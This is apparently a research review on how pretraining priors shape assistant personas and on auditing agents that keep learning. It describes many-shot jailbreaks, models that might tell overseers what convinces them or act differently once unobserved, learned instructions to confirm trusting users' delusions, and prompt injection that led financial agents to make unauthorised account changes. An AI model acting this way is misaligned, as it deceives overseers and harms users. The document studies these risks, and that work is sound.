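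| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents had lost its advantage after 5,000 unrelated examples, partly because the copy trained on answers improved. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this improvement is related to the format of the training examples. The large initial advantage is also hard to interpret, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

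Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues, who added their documents before post-training. But in another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave their documents to a model that had only been pretrained, and ordinary instruction training greatly reduced its compassion as well. The amount of data may matter more, since their documents came to about 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million.

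### A choice among characters

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, a theory of why pretraining should affect an assistant's character. To predict text well, a language model has to predict the people who write it and the people who appear in it, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many characters, or personas. According to the theory, this gives the language model a prior over what kind of character an AI assistant might be. Each post-training example then counts as evidence, raising the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowering the weight of the others. The result is a posterior over assistant characters, which the prompt can shift further.

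The theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. But models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives 99 per cent of its weight to a careful programmer and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The careful programmer writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. One example of insecure code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the malicious programmer's weight from 1 to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers will nearly always write it (say 90 and 95 per cent of the time), so one example leaves the malicious programmer's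 weight at about 1 per cent.

Marks and colleagues cite the experiment by Tice and colleagues as further support, arguing that more text about badly behaved AI led to a worse assistant. That is true of the models that saw the text late, but not of the model that saw it throughout. If post-training multiplied every model's odds of a misaligned character by the same factor, it could not change the models' order. If we take the rate of misaligned choices as the weight on a misaligned character, the fall from 45 to 41 per cent in the model with ordinary text means its odds were multiplied by about 0.86. The same factor would take the rate in the model that read about badly behaved AI throughout from 51 to 47 per cent, but it fell to 27.

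The theory can accommodate this if pretraining also changes what each character is likely to do. A model trained on a lot of text about misaligned AI may predict more precisely how such an AI would act, so each well-behaved answer in post-training would be stronger evidence against that character. This is plausible, but a theory this flexible gives developers little help in predicting how a new batch of text will affect a model.

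Minder and colleagues go further than Marks and colleagues and conclude that post-training can't install values the model did not learn in pretraining. Their evidence doesn't show this, because post-training on answers that expressed the constitution's values also improved the model that had never seen the comments. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is, and expect that much heavier post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character.

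They also report a case in which post-training meant to shape the assistant's preferences apparently also changed the model's forecast of an unrelated event, a coin flip. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and had the model continue the user's message. It gave heads, which meant the harmless task, a probability of 88 per cent, and tails 1 per cent. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version of the model usually gave each outcome a probability of about half.

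### When the prompt wins

A pretrained expectation can survive post-training and still be overridden by evidence in the prompt. Early experiments tested this with reversed labels. A model sees film reviews, with the favourable ones labelled negative and the unfavourable ones labelled positive, and then labels a new review. It will give the true label if it follows its pretrained sense of the words, and the opposite label if it follows the examples.

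Jerry Wei and colleagues ran such tests on several kinds of task in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), with 16 examples of each label. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones, so it was mostly following the prompt. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly. Larger models presumably had stronger expectations about what the labels meant, but their greater ability to learn from the examples outweighed those expectations. Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, while the versions trained on instructions did no worse than guessing.

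Small models have since given mixed results, so size alone doesn't determine whether the prompt overrides the prior. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Eight examples with reversed labels cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film reviews from above 90 per cent to between 47 and 48 per cent. That is about chance, so the examples disrupted the model's answers without reversing them. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks.

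Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, can predict when it will. They filled prompts with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist or a psychopath, and measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was to give the next answer in the same character. In simplified form, their model is

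log odds of the character = log prior odds + γ × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and the researchers estimate γ and α from the language model's behaviour. As examples accumulate, the probability stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off. The table shows this for two priors, with γ set to 1 and α to 0.5 for illustration.

| Examples in the prompt | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
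|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 |

Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the point at which the language model switched by steering it, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. In their account, steering changes the prior while the examples supply the evidence. For steering strengths left out of the fit, their predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the language model's behaviour.

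The exponent departs from the simplest Bayesian account, in which a learner treats the examples as independent, so each adds the same amount to the log odds and α is zero. When α is positive, later examples add less to the log odds, which fits the earlier finding that some models' uncertainty shrinks more slowly than Bayes' theorem requires.

If this account is right, post-training can make a bad character very improbable without removing it, and a long enough prompt will bring it back. Attackers already exploit this with jailbreaks that contain dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. An auditor who gave the model in the last column 16 examples would see the bad character in about one answer in twenty, while a user who gave it 100 would see it almost every time. These numbers are for an 8-billion-weight model. They would be different for a current model,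 but it is hard to say whether higher or lower, because larger models learn more from their prompts but heavier post-training may give the bad character a lower prior.

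## Is an agent with fixed priors easier to predict?

Bigelow and colleagues could predict when Llama 3.1 would take on a bad character because its weights, and therefore its prior over characters, stayed fixed while the prompt added evidence. If the model had also been updating its weights from conversations with users, a prior they estimated one week might have been out of date the next. The basic case for fixed priors is that an auditor who knows the prior can work out how the agent will respond to any given evidence.

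### What a written prior allows

The case is strongest when designers have written the prior down. Agent A's prior over marble bags is Beta(0.1, 0.1), which anyone can read and dispute. After h black marbles in n draws from a bag, A's forecast of black is (h + 0.1)/(n + 0.2), so an auditor can calculate A's behaviour without running it. Suppose A bets on black whenever its forecast is above 0.8. If the first marble from a bag is white, A won't bet until it has drawn five black ones in a row, which bring its forecast to 0.82. The auditor can list such thresholds before A places any bets, then check a few against the real agent. When recoloured objects confused AXIOM, its designers could find the assumption responsible and change it.

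Few designers could write down a complete prior for a messy real problem. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes a compromise in which a language model proposes several statistical models of the problem, each written as a program, and other software computes what each one implies given the data. The language model also supplies each program's prior weight, which the data then adjust. Suppose it gives the lopsided theory of the marble bags a weight of 0.9 and the even theory 0.1, and the data are three mixed bags. The even theory then has 95 per cent of the weight, and the forecast after one black marble from a new bag is 0.54. Averaging the programs' forecasts by their prior weights alone would give 0.88. An auditor could read every program, but the prior weights would be as hard to explain as anything else a language model produces.

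### Simple priors, surprising behaviour

Even with a complete description of an agent's prior, an auditor can't predict what the agent will do without knowing what evidence it will see. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities for a bag of marbles, 90 per cent black or 10 per cent black, and starts with equal weight on each. Every black marble multiplies its odds on the first possibility by nine, and every white marble divides them by nine. If the bag is really half black and half white, the agent's forecast of black is 0.89 whenever it has seen two more black marbles than white, and 0.11 whenever it has seen two more white than black. However many marbles it draws, it keeps switching between near-certainty in one possibility and near-certainty in the other. Someone who had only read the prior might have expected the agent to be unsure about such a bag.

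Designers often can't compute the exact posterior either. The calculation can be very slow, as it was for Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner, so practical systems usually approximate it, and an auditor has to check the approximation as well as the prior. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) studied transformers that had learned to approximate Bayesian inference. When the prior gave no weight to the process that generated the data, the transformers' predictions tended to converge on wrong answers, and their behaviour became less reliable and harder to predict. An exact Bayesian learner with the same prior would also be wrong, but an auditor could calculate how. For a network, the written prior is least informative in unfamiliar situations, which is where an auditor most needs it.

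A perfectly predictable agent can still do badly. Suppose A draws one marble from each new bag and can then pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next marble is the same colour. With bags that are mostly one colour, A gains about 12 cents per bet on average. If someone replaces them with bags that are exactly half and half, A loses 30 cents per bet on average and keeps betting because it never revises its prior, whereas Agent B would soon stop. An auditor could predict each of these bets, but preventing them would require changing A's prior.

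### Priors that nobody chose

Most AI systems have no written prior. Paul Christiano points out in *Learning the prior* (2020) that fitting a neural network to data uses an implicit prior, which depends on details such as whether the training method favours small weights or the solution that is easiest to find. This prior is very different from what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. Freezing the network's weights would keep this prior constant but wouldn't make it readable.

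Christiano considers this a reason that networks need so much data, and also a safety problem because such a network can generalise in ways people would not endorse. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrates this with a network that learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky is on snow. It could learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that a picture with a lot of white at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit the photographs. People find the first far more plausible, but a network may learn the second and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

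The danger is greater when people can't check the answers. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of the proposal, a system that answers accurately and one that tells its overseers whatever they would find convincing score equally well on every question the overseers can check. The second may be simpler to learn, since the network needs to represent only what the overseers can see. A network might also acquire an unrelated goal and predict well only while someone is checking, because doing so serves that goal. Christiano traces both problems to the network's inductive bias.

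The husky problem requires only that two rules fit the same photographs. The argument about hidden goals is much more speculative, because it depends on which goals are simplest for a network to represent, and nobody has a good way to measure that. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished draft, finds the arguments for dangerous priors inconclusive. It suggests that there may be some general way to control systems that learn first from unlabelled data and then from fine-tuning, but predicts that developers would still have incentives to push systems towards the limits of safe control.

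### Learning the prior, step by step

Christiano's solution is to replace the network's prior with a human one. Suppose D is a large set of past cases with known answers, and D* is a set of new cases that may be quite different. If D were small, a person could study it and then predict the new cases. The proposal tries to get the same result when D is too large for anyone to read:

1. Let z be a text of background beliefs, such as a guide to dog breeds or a list of assumptions about how economies grow. Ask people how plausible various versions of z are, and train a network to imitate their judgements.
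2. Ask people how likely a given answer y to a question x would be if everything in z were true, and train a network to imitate those judgements too.
3. Use both networks to search for the z that people would find plausible and that also explains the past cases well.
4. Give this best version, z*, to people and have them use it to predict a random sample of the new cases.
5. Train a network on their predictions and let it predict the remaining new cases.

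The third step maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the cases in D. Apart from the reversed signs, this is the quantity that Tarshish and colleagues say a Bayesian learner minimises, with people's judgements supplying both terms. No single person has to read all of D, because each judgement in the sum concerns only one case.

The table applies the formula to three versions of z for the huskies, using made-up numbers and natural logarithms. The third column is the probability that people using z would assign to each photograph's correct label.

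| Background belief z | Prior(z) | P(y \| x, z) | Score, 100 photographs | Score, 200 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like wolves | 0.2 | 0.95 | −6.7 | −11.9 |
| Snow means husky | 0.0001 | 0.99 | −10.2 | −11.2 |
| Huskies look like wolves, and the photographers of D found them on snow | 0.01 | 0.99 | −5.6 | −6.6 |

If the search considers only the first two rows, the sensible belief wins with 100 photographs and loses with 200. Snow is slightly easier to spot than a wolfish face, and with enough photographs that small advantage outweighs the human prior. The third belief solves the problem by explaining why snow was a good clue in D without implying that it will be one in D*. The method depends on the search finding beliefs like the third, which describe how the data arose as well as what the data are about.

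*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the formula picks the single most probable z, while Christiano wanted z to express uncertainty. A text z can still express some uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads instead of one number.

### Does the network's bias come back?

The last step still uses an ordinary neural network, with the same strange prior. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that neural networks work well when they can learn from as many examples as needed, from the same distribution as the cases they will face. People have already done the difficult work of generalizing from the old cases to the new ones, so the network only has to interpolate between their answers.

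This reduces the influence of the network's bias but does not remove it. Another commenter noted that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human predictions, would almost certainly answer some questions differently. Christiano also accepted that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

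Daniel Kokotajlo raised the more serious problem of rare failures. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, the network then answers 100,000 more, and each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic. The network has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers on the labelled cases, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average behaviour and that rare failures need a separate solution. But without something like this method, overseers would not know which answers were good, so they could not look for the bad ones.

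That is a fair defence, but it assumes the labelled sample is representative. In practice new questions keep arriving, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the possibility that a network could learn to track time in the real world, or to detect when nobody can modify it any longer. It could then answer as people would during training and differently later. Someone who had read and approved z* would still not know whether the network was following it.

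### Can people judge z?

A few pages of text would be easy to judge but could not contain everything a large network learns from its data. Christiano therefore imagined that z might be as large as a library, with AI systems debating its contents or breaking them into pieces small enough for a person to follow. This may be enough to use z, since recognising one dog requires only the parts about similar dogs, but judging how plausible the whole of z is seems much harder.

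Geoffrey Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* shows why with statements that each have a probability of 0.9. Four rewordings of the claim that huskies resemble wolves are nearly certain to be true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red lowers it to about 0.8. For a thousand such statements, the logarithm of the joint probability could be anywhere from −0.1, if they are all true or false together, to −105, if they are independent. Differences of less than four decided between wolves and snow in the table, so a modest error in judging how the statements depend on each other could change which z wins.

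People cannot simply sort the statements into independent groups. A generative network can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through a long series of small changes, with no natural point at which the two stop being related. Irving hoped that people might instead judge a few statements at a time and combine the results. Rohin Shah suggested a debate in which two AI systems keep dividing z until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person can judge. Irving replied that this seems to assume that judgements about pairs of statements determine the probability of the whole.

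*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the probabilities of pairs of statements don't determine the probability that all the statements are true together. Suppose the three statements are that a roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three, because a roll of 1 makes them all true. If the third statement is instead that the roll is 2 or 3, each pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can never be true at once. A dishonest debater could therefore use correct facts about the pairs to support a false claim about all three. The example does not show that every useful z would allow such tricks, and Irving thought that safety margins might make up for imperfect assumptions, but nobody has worked out how large those margins would need to be.

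### What a readable prior costs

Even if people could judge z, developers might not use the method if ordinary training gave them a more capable system. Christiano acknowledged from the start that searching for z could be much harder than fitting a network to the data directly. About a year later, he had come to think that z would have to look a lot like an ordinary network's weights to compete with that network. Irving also considers this likely. People would then need to understand the weights well enough to judge whether they were plausible, which is close to the problem the method was meant to avoid.

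*Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether it is time to give up on the proposal. One alternative is to work directly on interpreting the weights of ordinary networks. Barnes has said that no version of the proposal yet seems likely to work in practice, but thinks the direction is right.

A more modest version of the idea works to some extent. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, based on research from summer 2025, Biddulph and Carroll stored what a language model learned as text instead of changing its weights. The model attempted a set of tasks under written instructions, and a second model read the attempts and their scores and rewrote the instructions. They repeated this process, keeping the instructions that scored best. In one of three settings, the scoring deliberately rewarded agreement with delusional users, but only those who trusted AI uncritically. The resulting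 instructions explicitly told the model to look for signs of trust and then confirm the user's suspicions. Models that learned the same behaviour through ordinary reinforcement learning rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they treated trusting users differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then deleted the harmful instructions and kept the useful ones, which generally reduced the bad behaviour and improved performance on what they wanted. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning. Deleting the obvious instructions also did not always remove the behaviour. In a test where some questions came with misleading hints, telling the model that it was designed to interact with a grading script made it copy the hinted answer more often. The optimised instructions may also omit anything the model already did without them. A readable text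 can record what an agent has learned since training, but the agent still interprets that text using priors that nobody has written down.

### Fixed policies in a changing world

Developers who want predictable behaviour often fix an agent's whole policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Agent A has a fixed prior but still learns about each bag it draws from, whereas an agent with a fixed policy and no memory would learn nothing. Developers can test a fixed policy extensively before release, list the ways it fails and estimate the limits of its performance. Because the policy stays the same, they don't have to repeat this work to account for changes in the agent.

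An agent with fixed priors can still go out of date because the world has changed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that fixed policies are therefore not a safer option. They describe four kinds of change after deployment. An agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. Conditions also change for outside reasons, such as wear or new regulations. The people responsible for an agent may come to want different things from it, and it will meet situations that its training did not cover. A fixed policy then either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and Behdin and colleagues point out that both carry risks.

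They illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that rusts. The agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there, while friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of time. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies matched the learner once it had mastered the task. On the rusting one, they deteriorated because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. Thirty repetitions showed the same trend.

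An observer can predict that a frozen copy will push exactly as hard as before from any given position, but may not foresee that the rod will fall. With the learner, the observer can be fairly confident that the rod will stay up, but doesn't know in advance how hard the agent will push. If the force itself can do damage, the frozen copy may be safer even though it fails at the task. A third option is an agent with a memory. If developers had trained one on many levels of friction, it might have learned to recognise rust and push harder without changing its weights. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning could in principle do this, but consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough.

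Their evidence from real products mainly concerns performance. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, is trained further every hour and a half to two hours on which suggestions programmers accept. It now makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began using a matching system that learns continually, and earned over $30 million more a year as a result. Neither result shows that the learning system was safer than a fixed one. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials that alternated between the old and new systems before using the new one everywhere.

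Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to agents that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment and that cannot find a perfect policy beforehand. A program that has solved draughts, for example, has nothing left to learn. The first condition matters a great deal for safety. The pendulum's reward measures exactly what its designers want, but an assistant rewarded for users' approval might learn to encourage delusions, as the models in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment did. Unlike an assistant with a fixed policy, it could learn this after passing every test before release.

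Periodic retraining is a middle course in which developers freeze a policy, watch for signs that it is getting worse, and test a new version before replacing it. Behdin and colleagues object that this makes the agent wait for people to decide when and how it should change. The delay hurts performance, especially when conditions change quickly, but it also gives people time to test for safety. Whether it is riskier to wait or to update without a proper test depends on how fast the world changes compared with how long the test takes, and on how much harm an outdated policy can do in the meantime.

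The disagreement is narrower in practice than it first appears. Behdin and colleagues also advise developers to monitor agents that keep learning and to have a fallback policy ready in case one behaves unexpectedly. A fallback is useful only if developers already know how it behaves, so it would presumably be a fixed policy that they had tested. Like any fixed policy, it would become outdated as the system it controls changed. A fallback for the rusting pendulum might pass its tests at the start of the run but be unable to lift the rod by the end.

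## How can an agent that keeps learning be audited?

Unlike a frozen agent, an agent that keeps learning can change after release, so a test describes only the version tested. Agents A and B gave nearly the same forecasts about their marbles until mixed bags changed B's forecasts, so an auditor who tested them on the day of release would have reached almost the same conclusions about both.

### Why test results expire

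The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Users then object to refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will learn that people who object are usually legitimate, and it will refuse less often. The testers' finding is then out of date, although nobody attacked the assistant or meant to change it.

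Retesting the agent after every update would be expensive, and the agent might learn from the tests. It could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and be more cautious when it sees them. An auditor can avoid teaching the agent by testing a copy with its learning switched off, but needs the developer's help to get one.

Continual learning also weakens the methods that developers use to make a model safe. In *What happens after we solve continual learning*, a 2025 keynote talk, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out that many of these methods, including post-training based on feedback, assume a single, unchanging base model. Other safety researchers argue that developers currently benefit from being the last to train the model. They can correct what pretraining got wrong and keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. An agent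 that learns from its users may undo the corrections and pick up the missing knowledge. The chemistry lessons that weakened Minder and colleagues' models show that harmless material can do some of this damage.

### Prompt, memory and weights

The problem's severity depends on where the agent stores what it learns. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels, and a single agent can combine them.

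| Where the agent learns | How long the change lasts | How someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
| In stored memory, such as notes or files | From one session to the next | Delete or edit the entry |
| In the weights | Until further training changes them | Restore an earlier copy |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts only the third level as continual learning, because someone can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. This difference is real but easy to overstate. A memory may hold thousands of individually harmless notes, and an auditor who can read them all may still be unable to predict what the agent will do with them. Frieder's ARC agent learned whole games through its files while its weights stayed fixed.

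The difficulty of an audit also depends on whether copies of the agent share what they learn. If each user's copy learns separately, there may be millions of agents to audit. If all the copies share one memory or one set of weights, there is only one agent to audit, but one user can influence the agent that everyone else uses.

Specialists disagree about how soon this will matter. Nine safety researchers answered a small, informal survey in 2026, though not all of them answered every question. Five of seven gave less than even odds that agents capable of effective continual learning would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would be a continual learner. Eight of nine expected such agents to reflect on their own goals, but only three of seven expected early ones to change their goals significantly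 as a result.

Some of this disagreement may be about definitions. In two comments, respondents objected that the survey seemed to count only changes to weights as continual learning. One respondent thought continual learning might be closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and instruction files. The respondents did agree that continual learning would give attackers more chances to retrain a model for their own purposes.

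### Testing many possible histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the path that an agent's behaviour takes as it learns, which they call its trajectory. They want to measure both capabilities (what the agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Their proposal has four steps:

1. Put many copies of the agent through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Simulated users play ordinary customers in some runs and attackers in others.
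2. Pause each copy's learning at regular intervals and test its capabilities and propensities.
3. Use the results to train a monitor that takes an agent's current state and its next inputs, and predicts how it will score later.
4. Run the monitor on agents in use, and step in when it predicts trouble or becomes unsure.

For learning in the prompt, they point to Bigelow and colleagues' formula as an early example of such a monitor, because it predicts how many examples it takes to bring out a bad character.

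Testing in the sandbox does not guarantee good results for histories that the auditor did not try. If 1 per cent of histories end badly, an auditor who simulates 300 still has a 5 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). In a service with a million separately learning copies, that 1 per cent would be 10,000 bad agents. Even this calculation assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones.

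Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two further obstacles, drawn from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences between two agents' histories grow until the agents behave quite differently. A monitor cannot predict such a system far ahead, just as nobody can forecast the weather months in advance. The second is that an agent may have several attractors, or patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves.

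The copying model that Cui and Yu used to explain GPT-4's coin predictions has two attractors, all heads and all tails. If an auditor runs ten chains that each start with nine heads in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that every chain will end in all heads, and the auditor would miss the other attractor. Another run might reveal it, but running more chains cannot prove that the auditor has found every attractor.

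Developers could make these problems less likely by choosing learning rules that make slightly different agents converge, limiting how much an agent learns before a reset, or adding circuit breakers that pause learning when the monitor can no longer track the agent. No general-purpose learner may be able to avoid both obstacles, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle this. They have proposed a research programme but have not yet tested it as a whole. One of the surveyed researchers doubted that anyone can steer developers towards safer kinds of continual learning, since companies will adopt whichever kind works best.

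### Approving each update

A more direct approach is to use a gate that holds back every update until it passes a test. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, studied such a gate with a simulated robot that pushes objects. The robot starts with two tasks and is given eight more, one at a time. For each update, the gate runs the old and new policies from the same starting positions and records which succeed. It accepts the update only if the results show that the new policy is better at the new task and no more than 5 percentage points worse at any protected old task.

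The guarantee is that the chance of ever admitting an update that breaks these conditions is at most 5 per cent, however many updates the robot goes through. To achieve this, the gate divides the 5 per cent among the attempts. Attempt t may use

α(t) = 6 × 0.05 / (π² t²)

which is 3.0 per cent for the first attempt, 0.8 for the second and 0.3 for the third. The shares add up to 5 per cent over an endless series, but they soon become small, so later updates need stronger evidence.

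A gate can satisfy this guarantee by never admitting anything. Ma and Wu first tried a standard statistical test that uses only the range of possible scores. Even if an update changes nothing on the old tasks, that test needs 4,229 pairs of runs per comparison to confirm it. Three comparisons with two policies each would take 25,374 runs, more than their largest budget of 20,000.

Their alternative counts the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails, and needs only 117 pairs if the policies never disagree. If the new policy were 5 points worse, it would fail where the old one succeeded in at least 5 per cent of all pairs. The chance of seeing no such pair in 117 would be at most 0.95^117, or about 1 in 400.

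The table gives results from 32 repetitions with up to 2,000 test runs per update. The last column shows the average drop in success on tasks the robot had already learned.

| Rule | Updates admitted | Final success | Success lost on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Gate using the range of scores | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Gate using disagreements | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |
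| Admit everything, train on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Admit everything, train on old examples too | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gate in the second row has a perfect safety record because its robot learned nothing. Ma and Wu therefore want auditors to report missed opportunities as well as harmful updates. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one proposed update met all the conditions, but the gate adopted none of the updates that met them. The gate that used disagreements missed 60.4 per cent of its opportunities, and the gate that used the range missed all of them.

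The best policy in this simulation had no gate and kept practising old tasks while learning new ones, so the experiment does not show that gates produce better learners. A gate's advantage is that it provides evidence before an update takes effect, whereas the developers of the ungated robot would find out afterwards whether practice had been enough. The guarantee covers only the protected tasks under the test conditions, and it does not cover physical hazards. The number of test runs required also rises with the number of tasks and updates. With ten comparisons, the eighth update needs at least 4,440 runs just to confirm that nothing has changed.

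### Reference cases

It is often cheaper to keep a fixed set of cases and check how the agent's answers to them change. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, built a gate that does this. It needs no correct answers, because it compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible response. For one case, the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

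D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the old probability of a response, q is the new one, and the sum runs over all responses. D is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The gate compares the largest D among the reference cases with a fixed budget. If D exceeds the budget, the gate tries weights partway between the old and new ones and keeps the largest step that stays within the budget.

They tested the gate on a program that recognises six activities from motion data recorded by people's phones. The data arrived in five groups, each from different people, and the budget was 0.05. Without the gate, the program ended with an average accuracy of 93.04 per cent, but its accuracy on earlier groups had fallen 1.01 points from its best scores. With the gate, it lost nothing on earlier groups, but its final accuracy was 88.48 per cent. A version that stopped learning after the first group also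 lost nothing and reached 84.42 per cent. The gate therefore prevented one point of forgetting but lowered final accuracy by more than four points, which is not worthwhile unless the protected behaviour is unusually important.

The guarantee is exact for the reference cases because the gate has measured every one. It extends to other cases only if each is close to a reference case and the size of the change varies smoothly between neighbouring cases. Ariq and Shahid proved this but did not measure whether either condition held in their experiment. Developers also have to keep the reference cases out of the training data. Even then, each decision to accept or reject an update reveals a little about the reference cases, and a long series of updates could come to fit them.

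A fixed budget per update allows slow drift. Suppose an assistant refuses a certain dangerous request 95 per cent of the time and the budget for D is 0.05. One update can lower the refusal rate to 86 per cent, which gives a D of 0.043. If the gate compares each version only with the one before, the next three updates can lower the rate to 73, 58 and 43 per cent while staying within the budget. Comparing every version with the version developers released would stop the second update, since D between 95 and 73 per cent is 0.17.

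But comparing only with the released version creates the opposite problem. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill whose success rate starts at 30 per cent, rises to 90 and falls back to 26. A gate that compared the last figure only with the first would find a difference of less than 5 points and accept the 64-point fall from the peak. Auditors need both comparisons, one with the released version for behaviour that must not change, and one with the best confirmed version for skills the agent has gained since.

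### Financial agents that taught themselves

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) studies agents in a simulated bank and shows how much a test of ordinary performance can miss. The agents used a language model, Qwen 3.7 Flash, whose weights never changed. Each agent learned by writing text for its own later use, with one of three published methods. SkillOpt revises a document of instructions, ReasoningBank stores lessons from past successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory stores the steps of successful tasks. All three methods learned from the same records of 22 ordinary tasks, none of which included an attack. Li and Zhu repeated the whole process three times.

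The agents then received new versions of the banking tasks, first without attacks and then with hostile instructions planted in data they might read.

| | Before learning | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks done correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Tasks newly right, newly wrong (of 135) | – | 23, 10 | 25, 9 |
| Attacked runs in which the agent met the hostile text | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
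| Attacks that succeeded once it had | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded, all attacked runs | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Attacked runs with an unauthorised change to an account | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

With SkillOpt, the agent learned to look at past transactions and files before acting. This probably helped with its ordinary work, but also exposed it to more hostile text. The overall attack success rate is the contact rate multiplied by the success rate after contact, or 94.3 per cent × 56.2 per cent = 53.0 per cent. If the contact rate had stayed at 82.0 per cent, the overall rate would have fallen to 46.1 per cent. An auditor who measured only how well the agent resisted hostile text after encountering it would have reported that learning had made the agent safer.

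SkillOpt has its own approval gate, which accepted the new instructions in all three repetitions. The gate checked only performance on ordinary tasks, so it could not detect the rise in unauthorised changes. ReasoningBank improved the agent's ordinary work slightly more than SkillOpt did without making attacks more successful, so learning doesn't inevitably cause this side effect.

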